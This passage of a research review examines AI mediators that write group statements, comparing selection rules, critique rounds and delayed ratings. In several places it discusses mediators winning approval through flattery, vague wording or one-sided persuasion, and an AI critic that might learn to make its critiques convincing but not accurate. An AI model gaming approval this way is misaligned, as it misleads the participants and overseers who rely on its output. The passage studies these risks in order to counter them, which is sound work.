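They didn't test this explanation directly, and their sample texts give it mixed support. One question was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. The lookahead method, which considers sequences of up to four tokens, produced a statement that the state of democracy was "complex and multifaceted". Beam search produced a definite answer, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", although two of the five participants had answered yes.

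Beam search nonetheless had the best scores in the main comparison. The scores are perplexities, which are lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability, so lower is better. The model is prompted with each participant's opinion in turn, and the highest perplexity is the text's score. Over three questions, the average score was 2.87 for beam search, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine.

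This comparison is weak evidence of fairer statements. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and scored the beam-search statements, and the search had optimized almost the same quantity as the score. The Habermas Machine's statements came from the older Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that Llama may assign Chinchilla's style a low probability whatever the content. No people rated the statements in this comparison. In a separate check on statements about abortion, they describe the correlation between a similar likelihood score and people's ratings as "still somewhat low".

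Their appendix shows how much the results depend on which model scores the texts. Another small model, Gemma 2, wrote all the texts, including those of an imitation Habermas Machine. Gemma and Llama then scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked the results of six methods on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the average of the worst rank any participant gave.

| Method | Gemma's score | Llama's score | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
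|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Imitation Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search does well when the model that wrote the texts also scores them. When Llama scores them, beam search falls behind the best of five drafts, and in GPT-4.1's rankings it is only slightly ahead of the imitation Habermas Machine. Choosing whichever of 50 finished drafts gets the highest score from its least satisfied person does better than searching word by word.

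A further doubt is that the statement with the better score was less specific in a test with 41 opinions about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Beam search scored 3.29 and the imitation Habermas Machine 14.08, where lower is better. But the beam-search statement mostly lists broad needs such as affordable housing, better infrastructure and an inclusive community, while the other mentions traffic cameras, arts education, renters' rights and support for refugees. This was a single run, but it fits the worry that statements for large groups turn out bland.

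### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice produces a slate of statements, each representing part of the group, instead of one text that everybody must share. In the original 2024 version, Fish and colleagues fixed the number of statements in advance and required the slate to represent every like-minded subgroup large enough to deserve a statement. A pilot with hundreds of participants produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

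Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority gets 90% of the words and the dissenter 10%. A slate is unfair if some group's share of the words would cover another statement that all its members would rate above a certain level, while each of them is assigned a statement they rate below it.

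The PROSE system starts with a very high approval threshold. GPT-4o writes statements for clusters of people with similar views and predicts who would approve of each. If a statement has enough supporters for its length, the system adds it to the slate and removes those supporters from the pool. When no statement qualifies, the system lowers the threshold and tries again, until everyone has a statement.

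While building PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tended to rate short, generic statements too favorably when predicting what people would agree with. They therefore had GPT-4o give each statement two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement and one for how many details of the person's opinion it included. The final score is

agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5,

so a completely general statement loses a full point and a fully detailed one loses nothing. The instructions for writing also demand a single clear stance and a "VERY HIGH" level of detail.

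Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague wording won over more people in the Habermas Machine's groups. But if a mediator replaces the trained reward model with a general-purpose one, and the general-purpose model overrates generic text when predicting endorsement, the mediator could still select vague statements that its participants don't particularly like.

The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of drug reviews and on the Bowling Green opinions. Since the original reviewers were not available, another version of GPT-4o predicted, on a six-point scale, how satisfied people would be with their assigned statement. The predictions averaged between 3.4 and 3.9, 6–40% higher than with four simpler methods. The researchers also checked this model against real votes from Bowling Green. For 84% of the users tested, it gave higher average scores to the comments they had voted for than to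 those they had voted against.

The demand for detail only partly worked. The limit left about two words per reviewer, and one slate about a contraceptive pill includes two nearly identical statements, "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "This pill works well after initial side effects subside". Another entry consists only of the word "Disappointing."

A slate of statements can represent dissenters who would otherwise be left out. The member who opposed housing subsidies in the 2022 study would have had their own statement, or at least a claim to some of the words. Each statement also has to satisfy only people who already agree, so the mediator has less reason to drop commitments. But a slate removes the mediator's main protection against one-sided flattery, which is a divided audience. A mediator writing for people who all hate a drug can tell them they are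 right without annoying anyone whose approval of that statement counts. A slate also gives readers a range of opinion instead of common ground, so somebody still has to write the compromise.

### A veto for minorities

Chooi and colleagues keep the single text but give every minority a limited right to block it. Their criterion, the proportional veto core, comes from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with a share t of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the alternatives to it. A coalition of 30% can therefore block a statement that all its members rank below more than 70% of the alternatives. Smaller coalitions can block only the statements they like least.

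The simplest way to find a statement that nobody can block is to let people take turns striking out their least favorite. With 16 drafts and five participants, each would strike out three, and one draft would remain. A mediator could use its reward model's predictions in place of the participants' own choices.

Chooi and colleagues give an example that shows how the veto rule differs from the Habermas Machine's election. The writing model produces 99 neutral drafts that people regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, that draft wins under the Schulze method, because having many near-copies doesn't help a losing draft. Under the veto rule, a minority of more than 1% of the people can block the insulting draft, because they prefer the other 99% of the drafts.

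The mix of drafts therefore matters a lot. If most drafts are vague, a minority can veto one of the few specific ones because it offends them, and what remains will probably be vague. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the drafts must itself be broadly acceptable to the participants.

They tested the criterion on simulated voters. GPT-5-mini played 100 people with detailed background descriptions, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. Each voting rule had access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated how much they would have to weaken the veto right so that nobody in the full population could block the winner. A score of 0 means that nobody could block it even with the veto right at full strength.

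On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.0108, and choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings 0.0865. A randomly chosen statement scored 0.0609. The Schulze method did more than ten times worse than the veto rule, but its score was still small: weakening each coalition's claim by about one percentage point would have removed the objections to its average winner. On the other five topics, it scored 0.004 or less. These simulations suggest that the Schulze method's disregard for minorities is a real weakness but would seldom do much harm, at least when the choice is among ordinary opinions and not insults.

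Language models that wrote a new common-ground statement also did well with a mixed population, but not when all the voters were conservatives. With conservative voters on abortion, a model that had read 20 of their statements scored 0.23, where lower is better. A random choice scored 0.18, and the veto rule stayed near zero. The model seems to have written for the general public instead of for these voters, and its score improved to 0.11 when it was given descriptions of them. A mediator that relies on a model's own idea of common ground could therefore fail a group with unusual views, and a formal voting rule would offer some protection.

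### What a fairer rule can't remove

Under the veto rule, any one of the three participants can block one of the four invented speed-limit texts by preferring all three of the others to it. The first participant blocks the vague text, and the third blocks the plain compromise. No participant or group of participants can block the flattering text or the persuasive one.

Under the mean, the product, the minimum, the Schulze method and the veto rule, a text can't win if everyone scores another text higher. This is normally a minimal requirement of fairness, since it would be odd to impose a text when everyone prefers a different one. It also means that if two drafts are identical except that one praises the group, and the praise adds half a point to every rating, the plain draft must lose. The same happens if one draft adds a one-sided argument that raises every reader's rating.

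These rules can stop a majority from ignoring a minority, and a veto can also block a text that copies one member's opinion if enough of the others dislike it. Their effect on vagueness varies. In the invented example, the minimum rule picks the vague text, while the veto rule excludes it. The rules can't penalize flattery or persuasion that raises everybody's score, because they use only the scores.

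Tessler and colleagues note that a reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Even a fair count of its predictions would then put these people at a disadvantage. They suggest letting the count reflect how certain each prediction is, and showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. They concede that the first remedy doesn't fully remove the model's bias. The second would help someone whose views the model had misread, but if a participant really would rate a flattering text higher, the prediction would be accurate and there would be nothing to correct.

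PROSE, by contrast, lowers each score for generic wording before any rule combines the scores. Designers could do the same for praise or one-sided argument, but they would first need a way to measure each that doesn't depend on whether people liked the text.

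## Critique rounds, different questions and later ratings

Participants know things about a draft that their ratings leave out. A mediator could ask them what is wrong with it, whether it represents their view, or what they think of it a few weeks later.

### The Habermas Machine's second round

In the 2024 trial, Tessler and colleagues returned the winning statement to the group, and each member privately wrote a short critique of it. The writing model then received the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the machine drafted and selected revised statements as before. Finally, participants chose between the winners of the two rounds.

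Participants preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three main samples, and the preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's statements had a smaller lead over those of human mediators, winning 56% of the time in a comparison that involved no critiques.

People might prefer a revised statement just because they read it last or had put work into it. To test this, the researchers recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups again favored the statements that drew on the critiques (b = 0.34, p < 0.004). If that estimate is in log-odds, it corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The content of the critiques therefore helped, though effort or reading order may explain part of the larger margin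 in the main samples.

All of these results still measure approval. Critiques show the machine how it misreported people, but also which commitments lost it support. If one participant objects to a 20 mph limit in built-up areas, the machine can satisfy that person by writing "suitable limits in built-up areas". The study's data are public, so researchers could find out whether critique makes statements less definite by scoring each group's first and revised statements with DELTA, the measure of vagueness.

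### What participants can catch

People can most easily catch an error when it misreports their own view. The member of the 2022 speed-limit group who wanted lower limits could have replied, "I don't think the current limits are appropriate." Corrections like this are probably also why the revised statements gave minorities more weight.

Participants would have to see each other's opinions to catch misreports of them. This would be quick in a small group. Opinions in the trial averaged 65 words, so a participant could read those of the other four members in about a minute.

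Anyone can see that a text is vague, but only people who wanted a definite commitment have a reason to complain. All three participants in the invented example gave the vague text a 5, and their critiques might contain nothing worse than "fine". Asking each of them to name one policy that the text rules out would be a more direct test, because blank or conflicting answers would reveal the vagueness even if everyone was content with it.

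Flattery is less likely to draw a critique, because a sentence praising how carefully everyone has thought seems polite, and few people will ask a mediator to delete it.

Successful persuasion is even harder to notice, because people who now accept an argument are unlikely to call it one-sided. The first participant in the example supported the compromise from the start and would see little wrong with a case for it. Most critiques will come from readers the argument failed to convince, so a critique round may remove clumsy persuasion but leave effective persuasion in place.

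### Feedback on AI-written Community Notes

X has tried critique on a much larger scale with Collaborative Notes, which it introduced in February 2026. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues analyzed all 19,146 versions written up to May 5, 2026, which covered 10,600 posts and had received 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

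On average, the final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions gained more, although many got worse along the way. Some of this gain could have occurred even if the feedback was useless, because X replaces unpopular drafts more readily than popular ones, and a draft that scores badly partly by chance will tend to be followed by one that scores better. De and colleagues allow for the starting score when they compare kinds of suggestions, but not when they report the overall gain.

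The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions criticizing a note's sources and 31.3% of those offering edits, but only 1.2% of those expressing a moral or personal judgment. Although that is sensible for a fact-check, a group statement has to report moral and personal judgments, so a mediator with the same filter would discard the objections it most needs. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing anyone could verify. "That isn't my view" would also fall into this category, even though the person who wrote it knows best whether it is true.

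Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that feedback made the notes worse. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones, and the scoring model keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. They also covered different posts, and 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

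The shortage of raters grew with each revision. On posts with at least two versions, 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and by the fifth version the figure was 21.7%. Most of the people who could have said whether a revision met their objection did not rate it. Those who took part were also unusually committed: they had rated 936 notes on average, compared with 252 for the raters of other notes, and 83.3% had already earned the right to write notes. A mediator on an open platform would probably hear from a similar minority.

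### Critique in groups of a thousand

A statement for a thousand people can't mention everyone, so a participant it leaves out can't tell whether the mediator omitted one person or two hundred. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask how anyone would notice if such a statement rested on invented opinions. They propose two aids from AI safety research on supervising tasks too large for people to check on their own.

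One option Tessler and colleagues discuss is training a language model to write critiques. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. An AI critic could read all thousand opinions and report, for example, that 140 people opposed a policy that the statement presents as common ground. It could also list every compliment and every one-sided argument, which participants are unlikely to do. But if its developers trained it on how much people liked its critiques, it might learn to make them convincing instead of accurate. Tessler and colleagues mention critiques of critiques and debates between models as possible safeguards, both still under study.

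Their other aid is to merge the statements of small groups in stages, as in the example of 100 tables of ten. This reduces the reading enough to make checking feasible. At the average lengths in the 2024 trial, a thousand opinions come to about 65,000 words. A participant following the process from their own table to the final text would read ten opinions and two sets of ten statements, or roughly 3,200 words.

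Only the ten people at a table can tell whether its statement is right. Everyone else has to accept it, so an error missed in the first round carries into later ones. Critiques are therefore most useful before any statements are merged. Tessler and colleagues propose both ideas but have not tested them with a mediator.

### "Does this represent your view?"

People can feel accurately represented by a text that they wouldn't endorse as a policy. For example, the faithful statement about speed limits in the first section reports everyone's views correctly but contains no proposal to agree with. A mediator that selects texts by asking people whether they feel represented is more likely to produce such a statement than one that selects for endorsement.

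The 2024 trial offers weak evidence that the two questions have different answers. Tessler and colleagues had 155 outsiders judge statements by the machine and by human mediators. These judges rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's position. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the machine scored higher.) Participants therefore preferred the machine's statements even though outsiders did not rate them significantly fairer as summaries. However, a sample of this size could miss a small difference.

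*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), describes a mediator that selects statements by how well they represent participants' views. The participants are language model agents, each of which stands in for a Swiss lawmaker and can search a structured record of that person's speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. The agents of one party state their positions on a legislative proposal, and the mediator drafts four short statements. Each agent then lists what a draft gets right, what it leaves out and what it distorts, and adds a one-sentence verdict.

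A program converts the verdict into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing its wording with five reference sentences. The mediator keeps the draft with the highest mean rating, uses the agents' feedback to write four more, and repeats this for five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its mean rating reached 3.75. On twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the mediator's statements often covered more of a party's factions than the party's official communications did. The advantage appeared mainly in left-leaning and centrist parties.

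The comparison favors the mediator because the agents that judged the result had also guided its selection, and because parties often issue press releases to appear united. The rating may also measure more than representation. The thesis describes the question as "To what extent is your perspective represented in this statement?", but the verdict expresses overall agreement, and the reference sentences range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A simulated lawmaker that opposed a compromise could therefore give it a low rating despite feeling well represented by it.

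Averaging also brings back the problem of overlooked minorities. In the thesis's illustration, thirteen agents belong to factions of five, four, two and two, with mean ratings of 4.31, 3.96, 3.12 and 2.58. The overall mean is close to 3.75, yet the statement fails both small factions. The list of omissions and distortions is the part of the design most worth borrowing, and human participants could write one too.

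Changing the question doesn't by itself prevent vagueness. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of producing a statement in each of ten deliberations on their platform, where AI agents take part on behalf of their users. Two language models judged whether each statement represented each user better than a baseline text did. The models also rated each statement's actionability from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

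| Method | Judge | Preferred to baseline as representation | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's usual method: agents write and rank statements | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representation and actionability, because a text has to stay general to remain close to everyone. Their two AI judges differ on how large it is. The GPT model rated the specific text far worse at representing people, while the Claude model rated it almost as good as the platform's usual method on representation and nearly twice as actionable. Human users would have to settle which judge is right.

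A mediator could also ask more exact questions. It could show participants their original opinion and ask, "Does this text correctly report the opinion you wrote at the start?" The text would then get no credit for having changed the reader's mind. Asking "Could a stranger tell from this text which policies you support?" would count against vague wording. But participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, so relying on the original opinion risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Asking these questions alongside the usual one about agreement would show how far the answers diverge.

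### Ratings after further thought

Reflective endorsement is endorsement given after time, new information or further thought. None of the mediators described so far was trained on it. The 2022 system and the Habermas Machine were trained on judgments people made soon after reading, in the same session. PROSE used a language model's predictions, and Habermolt uses rankings by AI agents. The evidence for reflective ratings therefore comes from other tasks.

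*RLHS* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates the outcome of an AI consultant's advice. The people or models judging the advice see that outcome before they give feedback. A shopper might like a confident recommendation but rate it lower after learning that the product lacks a feature they need. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this feedback led to significantly more useful advice than immediate feedback did, and users remained satisfied. The paper cautions that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect, which public policies usually have.

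Rating group statements in hindsight could expose vagueness. If the three participants who gave the vague speed-limit text a 5 learned that a council had adopted it and then cut every limit to 20 mph, at least one of them would probably regret the rating. Hindsight is riskier as a check on persuasion, because a model would have to invent how a 20 mph limit turned out, and a rosy account would be another argument for the limit.

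In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead have each person reflect before the reward model is set up. The person comments on a few examples of an AI system's behavior. A chatbot guesses which features matter to them and suggests others they might consider, and the person responds. They then judge the example the model is least certain about. A language model uses the entire conversation as context to act as that person's own reward model.

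Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behavior in an apple-picking game, and nine used it for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The reward models predicted people's judgments with 68% accuracy in the game (averaged over the two possible answers), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. For the cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments did no better in the game than the version without the exchange, but it reached 79% for the cars. The language model was GPT-3.5, so a current one might do much better.

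The result is harder to interpret because people gave the judgments used for testing after they had talked to the chatbot. In interviews, several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the chatbot gave someone a new criterion, a reward model that had the conversation as context would predict that person's judgments better. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the chatbot's influence, which a reflective rating should help to detect.

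The neutral chatbot in the experiment with three-person discussions led people to change their opinions earlier and also improved the discussions that followed. Li and colleagues rated these discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores for justified arguments, respect for others and attempts to find consensus. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone in writing. The benefit appeared in groups with members on both sides of the issue.

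Reflecting alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people slightly more extreme than the video did. A mediator that asks people to "think again" could therefore strengthen their first reaction without improving their judgment.

One weakness is that Gemma 4 both ran the reflective chats and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages. Better discussion also differs from more accurate approval, and these groups never rated a shared text.

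### The persuasive text, three weeks later

The invented persuasive text won with ratings of 6, 6 and 4.5, while the same compromise without the one-sided argument got 6, 5 and 3. Later ratings would correct this only if the extra approval had disappeared by then.

If the delay does remove the whole effect of persuasion, the persuasive text drops to a mean of 4.67, level with the plain compromise. The compromise still doesn't win, because the flattering text has a mean of 5.17. If the pleasure of being praised has also worn off, the vague text wins with 5.

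Persuasion may also fade too slowly for later ratings to correct for it. Velez and colleagues found that about 60% of the shift in opinion from slanted chats remained three weeks later. At that rate, the persuasive text would still score about 6, 5.6 and 3.9, a mean of roughly 5.2. That would put it level with the flattering text and ahead of the other two. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of open persuasion had faded after five to ten months, but few public decisions can wait that long for a rating.

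If the ratings remain at 6, 6 and 4.5, there are at least three possible reasons, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between them. The one-sided argument may still be persuading people, or they may have checked it and found it sound. Or they may have stopped believing it but stand by the text because they have already endorsed it, much as people defend something they have worked for.

To narrow this down, researchers could randomly give some groups the persuasive version and others the plain one, then ask everyone about the policy weeks later without showing either text. If both sets of groups supported the 20 mph limit equally, the persuasion had faded, regardless of what people still said about the text. If support remained higher among those who had read the argument, the persuasion had lasted, and someone would still have to judge the argument itself.

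The virtual citizens' assembly run by Tessler and colleagues was a suitable setting for such follow-up questions. It met weekly for three sessions, so the second and third could each have opened with questions about the week before.

### Who comes back

The Habermas Machine's procedure takes about 15 minutes per question, including critiques. The reflective conversations that Blair and colleagues tested averaged 16 minutes in one study and 18 in the other, so adding one would roughly double the time. At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, the added conversation would cost $5 or $6 per person. That is modest compared with the cost of a citizens' assembly, but keeping people involved is harder. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people for a half-hour session, and 1,173 ended up in groups where everyone finished.

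People who have already left are harder to reach. Habermolt sends its users a weekly email that invites them to review something their agent did. Low and colleagues found that eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A revision also doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was, and a mediator that collects later ratings should do the same.

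Dropout is especially harmful when the unit is a group. If each of five members has an 80% chance of returning, independently of the others, all five return only about a third of the time. At the 41% return rate of Collaborative Notes, all five would return about 1% of the time. Paid participants would probably return more often than volunteers on X, but a mediator that must satisfy a whole group still needs every member to return.

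The people who don't return may also be the ones who liked the text least. Suppose the persuasion has worn off and the three participants would now rate the persuasive text 6, 5 and 3, but the third doesn't answer. The mean of the remaining two ratings is 5.5, the same as on first reading.
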